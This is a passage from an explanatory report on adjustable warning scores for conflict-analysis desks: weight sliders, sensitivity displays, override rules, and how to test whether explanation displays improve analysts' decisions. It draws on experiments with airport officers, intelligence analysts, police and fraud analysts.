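If the owners adopted her weights for everyone, each district's score would change by 10 × (preparation − tension). Districts with the same pattern as this one would lose their alerts, as would districts with tension and weakened restraints but no preparation, whose scores would drop from 60 to 50. No district would gain an alert. She sees the change as one of emphasis, but it would act like a stricter threshold, and she could not discover this from one district's screen.

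Time windows can matter more than weights. The district had 14 protests in the past month, up from 6 the month before. If 8 of the 14 fell in the last fortnight and 6 in the fortnight before that, a fortnightly comparison shows a rise of a third instead of a doubling. The tension branch then drops to 0 and the score, with the original weights, is 20, although the district is no calmer. A shorter window picks up a sudden surge sooner, but small counts can easily double by chance, for instance from one protest to two. The preparation branch also has a window, which limits the gap between recruitment and the arrival of arms. Recruitment began on 3 March and the arms arrived on 10 April, 38 days later, so cutting the permitted gap from 60 days to 30 would take the score from 60 to 40. An expert may have evidence for choosing this limit, such as how long armed groups in the region usually take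 between recruiting and arming.

The threshold slider has a peculiarity of its own. With the original weights, this tree can produce only multiples of 20, so no district can score between 60 and 80. Thresholds of 65 and 75 raise exactly the same alerts, and a slider with one-point steps would suggest a fineness that the tree doesn't have. If the owners raise the threshold to 80 for the whole desk, the results might be:

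| | Threshold 60 | Threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 14 |
| False alerts | 99 | 40 |
| All alerts | 115 | 54 |
| Precision | 14% | 26% |
| Recall | 80% | 70% |

The desk has 61 fewer alerts to handle but misses two more events, so it avoids about 30 false alerts for each additional event missed. If checking a false alert takes a day, the owners have to decide whether early warning of one outbreak of violence is worth 30 days of an analyst's time. Most conflict desks would probably say it is, provided they can get through 115 alerts. If they can't, they may not reach the alerts for those two events in time anyway. The owners could also keep both thresholds, with 80 for alerts that interrupt the analyst and 60 for a list she reads once a week.

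### Whether the warning survives other settings

A sensitivity display recomputes the score under several reasonable settings and shows the results together. For the district it could look like this:

| Weights (tension, preparation, restraints) | Protests compared by month | Protests compared by fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 20 | 55 | 25 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 60, alert | 20 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 65, alert | 15 |

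The alert remains in two of the six cells. A neighbouring district would score 80 in every cell if its tension and preparation branches both returned 1 whichever window the tool used. An analyst with time to review only one district has a reason to choose the neighbour, because switching between these weights would not remove its alert.

The table also shows why varying one setting at a time is risky. Moving weight from tension to preparation lowers the score in the monthly column but raises it in the fortnightly one. An analyst who tried the new weights only with the monthly window would wrongly conclude that they always lower the score.

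The same display should show how unknown facts could change the scores. If the silent peace committee has collapsed, every score rises by 20 points, and the monthly column becomes 75, 80 and 85. The alert then holds under all three sets of weights, so phoning the committee's chair would do more to settle the matter than discussing the weights. The call would not settle which time window to use, because the fortnightly scores would still be well below 60.

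"Two of six" depends on which settings somebody put in the table, so it is not a probability of violence. Adding three more rows could change it to five of twelve. Experts should agree on the ranges for the settings before anyone looks at the district.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe a public display of this kind for judging the safety of AI models. It rates 18 models using 19 public sets of test questions. Users can switch between a model's average results and its worst ones, which cuts the scores by 14 to 37 points. A slider, *w*, sets how much the model's general capability counts against it. With *s* for the safety score, where higher is safer, and *c* for capability, the formula is:

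score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

In an invented example, one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, and a second has 60 and 20. With the slider for capability's weight at 0, the first model scores 80 and the second 60. At 0.5 they score 57 and 69, and at 1 they score 40 and 80. The order reverses at about 0.3. Someone who reports that the first model is safer should therefore also say how little weight that conclusion gives to capability.

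Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Fifteen gave high ratings to the statement about being encouraged to check other settings, but only ten did so for the statement about understanding what the score does not represent. These ratings are self-reported and come from a small convenience sample, but they suggest that a slider can get people to explore settings without teaching them the score's limits.

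### Are people readier to use a forecast they can change?

Owners may hope that controls will also make analysts use the tool more. The best-known evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a study of how to stop people abandoning an algorithm once they have seen it err. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real American pupils had ranked on a maths test, from nine facts about each, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's predictions, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent among those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could replace 10 of the 20 predictions outright.

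The amount of control people had over the model's predictions hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47 percent of those who could not change the predictions chose the model, compared with 71 percent of those who could move them by 10 percentiles, 71 percent for 5 and 68 percent for 2. Two percentiles is small compared with the typical error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control over the result without needing much.

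In a third experiment, 818 people made ten predictions by an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. People who could adjust the model by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust it freely. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who chose limited adjustment, 20.3 for those who chose free adjustment and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement. People who left the model alone were off by 18.2, which is not statistically different from 17.9, so the limited adjustments did not detectably improve the predictions. They helped by keeping people close to a model they might otherwise have rejected.

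In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The share choosing the model rose from 51 percent to 74 percent when people could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles. The researchers also showed half the participants charts of how the model used each input, such as temperature or time of day. Of those who saw the charts, 64 percent chose the model, compared with 60 percent of those who did not, and the difference was not significant. Participants saw the charts only once, before they started, so the result is weak evidence about displays that explain each case as it comes up. It is still evidence against assuming that explaining a model will increase its use as much as letting people adjust it.

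In all these experiments people changed the forecast itself, which corresponds to an override. A weight slider gives control over the calculation, and the evidence for that is thinner and more mixed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) found that people were more willing to use a model when they could choose the algorithm that trained it, but not when they could change its input factors. Giving them control over both the process and the outcome worked no better than either alone. Cheng and Chouldechova also had difficulty reproducing the earlier finding about adjustable forecasts and confirmed only part of it. A review of business forecasting software, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), cites more encouraging research, in which control over the choice of model and its parameters raised satisfaction and reduced later adjustments.

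This evidence does not show that warning officers would behave the same way, because the participants in the pupil and bicycle experiments were not professional forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues called for research on such professionals.

### Do the changes improve the forecast?

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the pupil-ranking task to 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland. Participants chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they could not change the prediction, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. They changed the least accurate predictions less often than the others (60 percent compared with 64 percent),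 and by smaller amounts when they did.

These participants had the same nine facts as the algorithm, so they had little basis for deciding which predictions were bad. Company forecasts offer a fairer test, because a planner may know about a sales promotion that is missing from the software's data. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies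 and found weaker results, with adjustments typically improving accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products.

The company evidence seems to contradict the laboratory advice to keep adjustments small, probably because people in the two settings know different things. Someone who has only the model's information should stay close to the model, but someone with an important new fact may need to move far from it. In companies, large adjustments are more likely than small ones to reflect such a fact. Suppose an analyst at the conflict desk learns from a mediator that the "arms delivery" was farm machinery. The preparation branch should then return 0 and the score should be 40. A rule that limited her to five points either way would leave the district at 55. She should be able to correct the finding itself, with no limit on how far the score moves, and leave the weights alone.

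Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, review why so many adjustments fail. People see patterns in random movements and make too much of the latest event. They also count information twice by adjusting for something the forecast already includes. For example, an analyst who raises the district's score "because of the arrests" counts them twice, since the tension branch already includes them. Some forecasters make adjustments to feel that the forecast is theirs or to justify their job.

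*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) develops a theory of that last motive. An employer can learn something about workers' skill from whether they follow an algorithm or overrule it. Less skilled workers would do best for the firm by following it, but doing so may reveal that they have nothing to add. If the theory holds at a warning desk, a manager who praises analysts for "adding value to the score" will get more overrides, including from analysts who have no new information.

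Sales planners forecast quantities and learn the outcome within weeks, while conflict analysts deal with rare events and wait much longer. The analysts' biases may also differ from the planners'. An analyst who expects to be blamed for missing a massacre has a reason to raise scores regardless of the evidence, and one who is tired of false alarms has a reason to lower them.

### Tools that analysts can rewrite

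*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that let analysts at a university's security operations centre rewrite its instructions. The centre checks alerts about the network, and the researchers built the assistant while two of them worked there as analysts. It uses a language model to collect evidence about an alert and draft the closing report. It can search the centre's systems but cannot change anything in them. Its standing instructions set the order in which it consults sources, when it stops a line of inquiry, and how it lays out the report. Analysts could save several named versions of these instructions and switch between them, and a shared default remained available.

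The researchers compared 108 drafts with the reports that analysts eventually filed, using a measure of shared wording on which even a report written from scratch scores about 50 percent. Median reuse was 98 percent when analysts had written the instructions themselves, 70 percent under the original default, and 94 percent under a revised default that changed only the report's layout. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using the layout analysts wanted, which weakens the case for letting them adapt their tools. Use was voluntary, and three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. Nobody independently checked whether the verdicts were right, so high reuse shows that analysts relied on the drafts, but not that they were right to do so.

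Some private adjustments should become changes for everyone. The assistant was uncertain about 40 of the alerts, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were caused by a web address typical of a service that students use to make their own computers reachable from outside. The analysts knew this was common on a university network, but the assistant lacked this information. Adding it to the shared default would save everyone from making the same correction. Such alerts should still be checked before they are closed, since an intruder could use the same service.

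Private instructions can also reinforce an analyst's early conclusions. When working by hand, some analysts at the centre stopped consulting outside sources once they saw a harmless explanation, which saves time when the explanation is right. If an analyst writes this habit into the assistant's instructions, its drafts will tend to agree with her and lack the evidence that might have changed her mind.

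Tools for learned models also let users make changes. *Deriving and Visualizing Predictive Rules for Disease Risk*, by Sciacca, Grasso and colleagues, describes medical software from Rulex, the company they work for. The software derives if-then rules from patient records. Users can edit the rules in a table that keeps a history, so they can reverse any change. On a separate dashboard, a clinician can change a patient's values and see how the estimated risk changes. Sciacca and colleagues suggest using this to simulate the effects of treatment or lifestyle changes. That goes too far, because the rules are based on resemblance to past patients and not on causes, just as the Early Warning Project's scores are based on resemblance to countries in the past.

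The bicycle model used by Bohlen and colleagues would be easy to edit because it has a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In a conflict model of this type, an expert could redraw the curve for protests without changing the one for arrests. Suppose the protest curve shows risk falling once a district has more than 30 protests a month, perhaps because governments used to send peacekeepers to the most turbulent districts and the peacekeepers prevented violence there. An expert might find the drop absurd and flatten the curve. Her edited model would then fit past cases less well but give better warnings if no peacekeepers are coming this time. A test on old data cannot show whether her change will improve future warnings, so the people who approve it need to hear her reasoning as well as see the test results.

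### Keeping analysts from tuning the score to taste

The main danger of adjustable parameters is that people stop adjusting when they like the answer. An analyst who thinks the district is quiet tries weights of 30, 50 and 20, gets 55 and closes the alert. A colleague who is worried about it tries 50, 30 and 20, gets 65 and takes this as confirmation. Both used weights that an expert could defend, and neither learned anything about the district. Their opinions now look like calculations, which is worse than having no controls, because a reader of their reports would trust a calculation more than an opinion.

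The simplest protection is to keep the official score as a fixed baseline. The screen should always show it beside the altered score, list every parameter that differs, and offer one button to restore the official settings. A display such as "Official 60, alert. Your settings 55, no alert: tension weight 30 instead of 40, preparation weight 50 instead of 40" is hard to misread. Any report that mentions the altered score should also give the official one.

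Sliders also need limits. If experts can defend a tension weight anywhere from 30 to 50, the slider should allow only that range. A weight of 0 would remove the branch, which changes the model rather than its emphasis. Limits don't solve the problem for cases near the threshold, such as this district, whose score can still go from 55 to 65 within the permitted range. The sensitivity display helps more here because it shows the analyst both results before she can settle on the one she prefers.

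An analyst who overrides a score should have to write down a reason. Petropoulos and colleagues cite research in which this reduced unnecessary adjustments to forecasts. Guidance on when to adjust did not help in one experiment, and neither did a rule against small adjustments. Most of this research took place in laboratories. A useful form would ask whether the analyst has a fact that the tool lacks, has found an error in its data, or disagrees with its weights. If she has a new fact, she should name the source and confirm that no indicator already counts it. If she disagrees with the weights, her objection applies to every district with the same pattern, so she should send it to the people who maintain the model. Overriding the score for one district would treat it differently from others like it.

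It helps if an analyst records her own estimate of the risk before she changes any settings. Reviewers can then see whether her changes always move the score towards that estimate. The software could also count the settings she tried, because a score of 55 on the first attempt is better evidence than the same score on the fourteenth. But analysts will stop experimenting if managers read every experiment. A fair compromise is to delete the log of an experiment unless the analyst cites its result in a report or an override.

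Changes that apply to everyone need back-testing, which means running the new settings on past cases and counting the true and false alerts they would have raised. With so few events, the results can mislead. If ten settings each had a true recall of 80 percent and their results were independent, the best of the ten would catch at least 18 of 20 past events about nine times in ten, purely by luck. Real settings overlap, which reduces this effect, but anyone who picks the setting with the best result will still overestimate its recall. The owners should choose the settings on older cases and report the results on later ones that played no part in the choice. They should also test on the data as it stood at the time, without later corrections, and list which districts would gain or lose an alert.

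Reviewers can use the stored scores to judge overrides the same way they judge dismissed alerts, by comparing the number of true alerts that analysts cancelled with the number they would have cancelled at random. This works for the desk as a whole but not for individual analysts, because someone who cancels six alerts at random has about a 40 percent chance of cancelling no true ones.

The records can also improve the forecast directly. *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement*, a study of demand planning, compared restricting people's adjustments with feeding them into the statistical model. Feeding them in improved accuracy in every scenario tested, but by less than restriction did where restriction worked well. A conflict desk would need many years of overrides to fit such a model. In the meantime, its reviewers can read the reasons for overrides together every few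 months. If five analysts have cancelled alerts because a harvest festival doubled the protest count, the software's owners should correct how it counts protests.

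## Testing whether a display improves decisions

A new display can make analysts happier with a score, or more willing to accept it, without improving their decisions. The tool's owners can check for this before the display goes live by running an experiment on cases whose outcomes they know. If each case takes ten minutes, an analyst will need a little over two working days to review 100 cases.

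### How to run the test

For each case, the analyst first sees the information she would normally have, without the score, and records whether she would escalate the case. She then sees the score, either alone or with the new display, and decides again. If she decided only once, after seeing the score, nobody could tell whether she followed it or would have reached the same answer anyway (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people to judge first.

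This design is slightly artificial. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people at work often see the advice from the start, and that someone who has already given an answer may stick to it. The test may therefore understate how readily analysts follow the tool in their normal work. To check, the owners can show the score from the start for some cases and compare the final decisions.

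Analysts differ in skill, so each should judge cases both with and without the display. No analyst should see the same case twice, because they may remember it. Half the group can take cases 1 to 50 with the display and 51 to 100 without it, while the other half does the reverse. Some analysts should start with the display and others without it. Those who start with it may learn what usually drives the scores and still use that knowledge once the display is gone, which would make the display look less useful than it is.

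The test has to include cases the tool gets wrong, or the display that makes analysts follow the tool most often will look best. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* describes a sensible way to choose cases. The researchers picked 250 brain scans, more than half of them difficult, while keeping the software's error rates close to those in the full collection.

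The kind of error also matters. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person may learn to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can. A display that groups copies of the same news report could help an analyst see that duplicates had pushed up a score, but no display of last month's indicators could have helped predict violence set off in a quiet district by an unforeseen assassination. The designers should mark beforehand which errors left evidence that an analyst could have found, and report the results for those separately.

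The participants should be the analysts who will use the tool, with access to their usual sources. This makes past cases hard to use on a conflict desk, because a regional expert remembers which districts saw violence. Giving her districts from another region avoids this but removes the local knowledge she would use at work. Another option is to use current cases and wait for the outcomes, which may take a year.

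The owners then compare the analyst alone (her first judgements), the tool alone (its scores against the threshold) and the two together (her final decisions). Beating the analyst alone is a weak test. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that in many experiments people did better with AI mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could have gained by always following it. The combination should also beat the tool alone, unless law or ethics requires a human decision anyway.

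### Two ratios and a worked example

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios, one for each way of handling a disagreement correctly:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept / cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice

In an invented test of 100 cases, the results might look like this:

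| At first | Cases | Finally right, score only | Finally right, with display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Only the analyst right | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 79 |

The display raises relative AI reliance from 60 to 80 percent and lowers relative self-reliance from 50 to 30 percent. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but analysts abandon more of their correct judgements when the tool is wrong.

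The display prevents four errors and causes two, but whether that is a gain depends on how serious each error is. Suppose the four are false alarms that would each have taken a day to check, and the two are outbreaks of violence that the analysts expected until they saw a low score. If the desk values early warning of one outbreak at 30 days of an analyst's time, the display saves 4 days and loses the equivalent of 60. If the display instead prevents four missed outbreaks and causes two false alarms, the desk gets four more early warnings for two days of extra work. The owners can't choose between the versions until they have counted false alarms and missed outbreaks separately.

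The gain in accuracy also doesn't show that the display helped analysts tell right scores from wrong ones. Analysts side with the tool in 17 of the 30 disagreements without the display and in 23 with it. Because the tool is right in two-thirds of these disagreements, siding with it more often raises average accuracy even if analysts choose at random when to do so. Choosing at random would give an average of 75.7 correct decisions if they sided with the tool 17 times and 77.7 if they did so 23 times, a difference that equals the entire gain. Schoeffer and colleagues show more generally that accuracy can rise just because people follow a tool more, and they recommend separating reliance from decision quality. Something similar seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points with no sign that participants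 had become better at recognising wrong advice.

In the example, the tool alone gets 80 cases right, and analysts get fewer, with or without the display. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following a tool too much or too little from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. An analyst who always knew whether she or the tool was right would side with the tool in 20 disagreements and get 90 cases right. Without the display, analysts side with it in only 17, which would give 87 correct decisions if they chose those cases perfectly. Of the 13 correct decisions they miss, they therefore lose 3 by siding with the tool too seldom and 10 by doing so in the wrong cases. With the display, they lose 3 by siding with the tool in three disagreements too many and 8 by choosing the wrong cases. Persuading these analysts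 to trust the tool more, or less, would therefore recover little. They need information that helps them tell when the tool is right. The highest achievable score is probably below 90, because for some disagreements no such information exists.

Both ratios leave out the 70 cases in which the analyst and the tool agree at first, because agreement doesn't show that the analyst relied on the tool. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments used an older method that counts those cases. By that method, the analysts in the example follow right advice in 72 of 80 cases (90 percent) even without the display, although they had already reached the right answer in 60 of those 72.

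The owners should still count how often analysts change their minds after initially agreeing with the tool, even though the example assumes this never happens. An analyst who sees that the score depended on a duplicated report may reverse a wrong judgement that matched the tool's score. Neither ratio includes these corrections, which are among the best results a display could have.

### Why a questionnaire cannot replace the test

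Questionnaires are cheaper than measuring behaviour, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used both. The most common questions were about people's confidence in their decisions, and others covered trust, mental effort, usefulness or understanding. According to Raees and Papangelis, the objection to trust ratings applies to all of these answers. A rating usually sums up the tool as a whole, but the test has to show what the analyst does in each case. In the worked example, whether the analyst rated the new display higher, lower or the same, her rating would not show that she now resists wrong scores less often.

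Ratings of understanding and satisfaction don't measure whether a display improves decisions. An analyst may be able to explain how an AND node works and still not realise that both arrest reports came from one news agency. A display that makes it quick and comfortable to agree with the tool will please a busy analyst even when the tool is wrong.

Questionnaires are a weak measure even of plain reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI system accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. When the software highlighted the words behind its advice, relative AI reliance rose from 30 to 39 percent, but the average trust rating stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. A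 team using only the questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

It is still worth asking analysts which labels confused them and what they could not find. Trust ratings can also be useful if the owners collect them repeatedly. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, says that appropriate reliance depends partly on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance.

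### How rare events distort the results

A random sample of the conflict desk's districts would contain hardly any violence, so a test designer may want to add extra violent cases and extra wrong scores, but either addition can change how participants behave.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 lay people to diagnose invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants judged first and then saw advice from one of two AI models. One model had learned from equal numbers of each disease. The other had learned from data in which about nine cases in ten were dengue, although the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. Everyone worked through 60 cases with each model, and each model gave wrong advice in exactly half of them.

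The two models were equally accurate in the test, but people relied on them very differently. With the balanced model, relative AI reliance was 55 percent and relative self-reliance was 58 percent. With the dengue-heavy model, the figures were 12 and 75 percent. Participants probably noticed that the second model was biased and stopped following its advice even when it was right, as von Felten and colleagues suggest. Looking at self-reliance alone, one could mistake this for better judgement. A warning tool tuned to produce false alarms is skewed in much the same way, so a fair test of its display needs to include the tool's usual kinds of errors in realistic numbers.

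The dengue-heavy model also affected participants' first judgements. As the session went on, they chose dengue more often even before they saw the advice. First judgements made late in a session may therefore not reliably show what analysts would do alone, so the owners should collect a batch of unaided judgements before anyone sees a score.

Making half the advice wrong is useful because relative self-reliance can only be measured on wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues also made half of theirs wrong. But the models in the two experiments were right 73 to 86 percent of the time on ordinary test data, so participants who noticed how often the advice was wrong had good reason to trust it less than users of the real tool would.

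People also change their threshold when events become more common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that about 1 percent of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. The settings differed in other ways, but one would expect radiologists to take more care when they believe they are screening real patients.

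Testing a tool on an unusually high share of positive cases can make its effect look like the opposite of what it would be at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They found 81 percent of the cancers without AI and 75 percent with it, which suggests that the AI made them miss cancers. In ordinary screening, however, other radiologists had found only 61 percent of the same cancers, with far fewer false alarms. The high share of cancers had probably made the test readers more willing to flag a case, and the AI, whose threshold was suited to ordinary screening, moved them back towards normal practice. In ordinary screening, the AI might not have made radiologists miss more cancers.

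At the conflict desk, 14 percent of alerts come true, so the share of true alerts in a test should be close to that. If the owners need a higher share, they should at least reweight the results to 14 percent. Suppose a display raises the share of true alerts that analysts escalate from 70 to 80 percent but lowers the share of false alerts that they close from 80 to 75 percent. In a test where half the alerts are true, accuracy rises from 75 to 77.5 percent. When 14 percent are true, it falls from 78.6 to 75.7 percent. Reweighting adjusts for the different mix of alerts, but it can't correct for analysts who behaved differently because they saw so many true ones.

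The desk could avoid that problem by copying Evans and colleagues and mixing a few disguised past cases into each week's work. The analysts would have to agree to this in advance, as the radiologists in that mammography study did. The software would also have to stop a test case before anyone acted on it. The radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report.

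### When only a dozen experts exist

In the worked example, only 10 of the 100 cases count towards relative self-reliance. If an analyst keeps her original judgement in 5 of them, her true rate could be from about 20 to 80 percent. The table below shows roughly how many judgements a test needs per version of the screen to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the changes in the example.

| Change to detect | Judgements needed per version |
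|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance, 60 to 80 percent | 400 |
| Relative self-reliance, 50 to 30 percent | 930 |
| Accuracy, 77 to 79 percent | 6,700 |

Twelve analysts could detect the fall in self-reliance by judging about 155 cases each, but they could not realistically detect the change in accuracy. These figures assume that every judgement is independent. Judgements by the same person or about the same case tend to be alike, so a real study usually needs more of them.

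Splitting a small group in two makes effects even harder to detect. *It makes you think* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted office work, had 12 people in each of two groups. It reports that this gave a 47 percent chance of detecting even a large effect, and that an 80 percent chance would have required about 26 people per group. When each person uses both versions, differences in skill largely cancel out. Von Felten and colleagues calculated that 34 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect with this design.

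Radiology researchers often work with a handful of experts who each read many cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) presents free software for planning such studies. In its example, which compares two kinds of scan, the goal is an 80 percent probability of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. Six radiologists would need to read 170 cases and five would need 213, but with three, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. AUROC requires a rating for each case instead of a yes or no, so a conflict desk could ask for an estimate from 0 to 100, which also gives more information per case.

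Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers if the results are meant to apply to similar readers. With fewer, they advise an analysis whose conclusions cover only the people tested. That analysis may also be enough for a warning desk whose entire staff is twelve analysts, because the owners want to know whether the display helps those twelve. They can repeat the test when the staff changes.

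A pilot makes better use of scarce experts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. The pilot also shows where analysts and the tool tend to disagree, so the owners can include more of those cases in the main test and reweight the results afterwards. Including too many, though, will make the tool look unreliable.

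If the test is still small, the owners should publish each analyst's results and the range of effects consistent with the data. Finding no significant difference among twelve people does not show that a display is harmless. Interviews can help explain the results, so whenever an analyst abandons a correct judgement, someone should ask her afterwards what on the screen persuaded her. If three analysts took the same blue bar as evidence of safety when it meant missing data, the designers should fix the bar without waiting for a larger sample.

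## What studies with professional users found

Few experiments have tested explanations on professionals, and none of those described here involved conflict-warning analysts. The closest come from airport security, intelligence analysis, policing, fraud detection and medicine. Displays that showed more of how a tool worked often made these professionals more trusting or more confident. Decisions improved less often, and when they did, the tool's advice usually contributed more than the explanation.

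### More trust without better decisions

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, the software checklist based on nine standards for intelligence reports. They built two tools, each with one version meant to score well on the standards and one meant to score badly. Two of the scorecard's creators were on the team.

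The first tool compared the photograph on an identity document with one from the airport and recommended "same" or "different". Half of the 146 US airport security officers in the study used a standard version, and half used a transparent version that also showed how confident the tool was, checked whether the document had expired, and had a page about the data behind the tool. The officers judged 80 pairs of faces, recording their own answer each time before they saw the tool's.

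On one questionnaire, officers rated their trust at 4.62 with the transparent version and 4.18 with the other. On a second trust questionnaire, the scores were 4.26 and 4.00, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy was 0.77 with the transparent version and 0.75 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the spread of the results, the true effect could be anything from about half a percentage point worse to 4.5 points better, so a big improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. Officers also took longer with the transparent version, averaging 13.3 seconds per decision instead of 11.3.

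The tool alone was right on about 60 percent of the 40 hard pairs and more than 95 percent of the 40 easy ones, or roughly 78 percent overall. With either version, officers did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation. They could have used the confidence figure to decide which recommendations to doubt, but it evidently did not help them enough to make a difference.

Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security tried the second tool, which grouped and summarised documents. They had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictitious city and write a 250-word report, which four researchers graded against the known answer. The 11 analysts with the transparent version could open the original documents and see how topics clustered. Their reports averaged 2.82 and those of the 12 analysts with the plainer version averaged 3.33,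 but this difference is not significant either.

With a sample of 23 and grades that varied this much, the transparent version might lower report grades by about two points or raise them by one. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 2.2 points, which is large compared with average grades of around 3. The trust ratings are also uncertain. On the first questionnaire, the analysts' scores differed by 0.69 and the officers' by 0.44, but only the officers' difference was significant. These results don't show that transparency raises trust among airport officers but not among intelligence analysts.

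The experiment exposed a possible fault in the transparent version's display, which drew topics as bubbles. Salehi and colleagues suspect that some analysts thought a large bubble meant an important topic, when it actually meant a normal one. The analysts were looking for something abnormal.

In the experiment, people who rated a tool highly on the scorecard also tended to trust it. But they gave both ratings at the end of the same session, so the link may partly reflect whether they liked the tool. Salehi and colleagues did not measure whether people's trust matched the tool's performance, and they warn that high scorecard ratings need not lead to better results.

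A study of predictive policing, in which software suggests where crime is likely, found a similar gap between trust and decisions. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers to decide where to send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, an officer read investigation notes, picked a hotspot on a map, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and made a final choice. Some officers saw only the recommendation, while others also saw an explanation in text, pictures or both, giving the main factors, a confidence figure and a similar past case.

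Officers who had both text and pictures rated their trust at 61 on average, on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41 for the other officers. These averages come from about three and nine officers respectively, so one officer with unusually high trust could account for much of the difference. Officers chose the right hotspot in about four of the eight rounds, and 180 lay users did so in about three. No form of explanation produced appropriate trust among officers or lay users on any of the researchers' measures.

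However, the design gave explanations little chance to help. The AI was right in two of the four rounds where it had good data about the area, and in two of the four where it had poor data. An officer who followed it only when its data were good would therefore have gained nothing. The investigation notes pointed to the right hotspot in five rounds, so officers could have done slightly better by ignoring the AI and following the notes. The researchers also had to decide which answers were right, because nobody can be certain where a patrol should go. The study is better evidence that explanations can raise trust without good reason than that they can't help people find errors that leave visible clues.

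Half of the officers wrote that they worked out their own answer before looking at the AI's, and some valued its advice when it matched their own. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which police officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. If people use an explanation mainly to confirm what they think, it will do little to help when they are wrong. One officer objected to any use of AI in policing, and no change to the display can address that objection.

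### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

Two experiments on payment fraud used the same three professional analysts and the same retailer's scoring model, yet reached different conclusions. The retailer's system automatically approves low-risk payments and blocks high-risk ones. People review the payments in between, where the model is least certain.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the payment details, then added the model's score, and then an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Half the payments in the test were fraudulent. Accuracy was 62.0 percent with the details alone, 51.0 percent with the score added, and between 56.5 and 59.7 percent with an explanation as well, depending on which of three methods produced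 the list.

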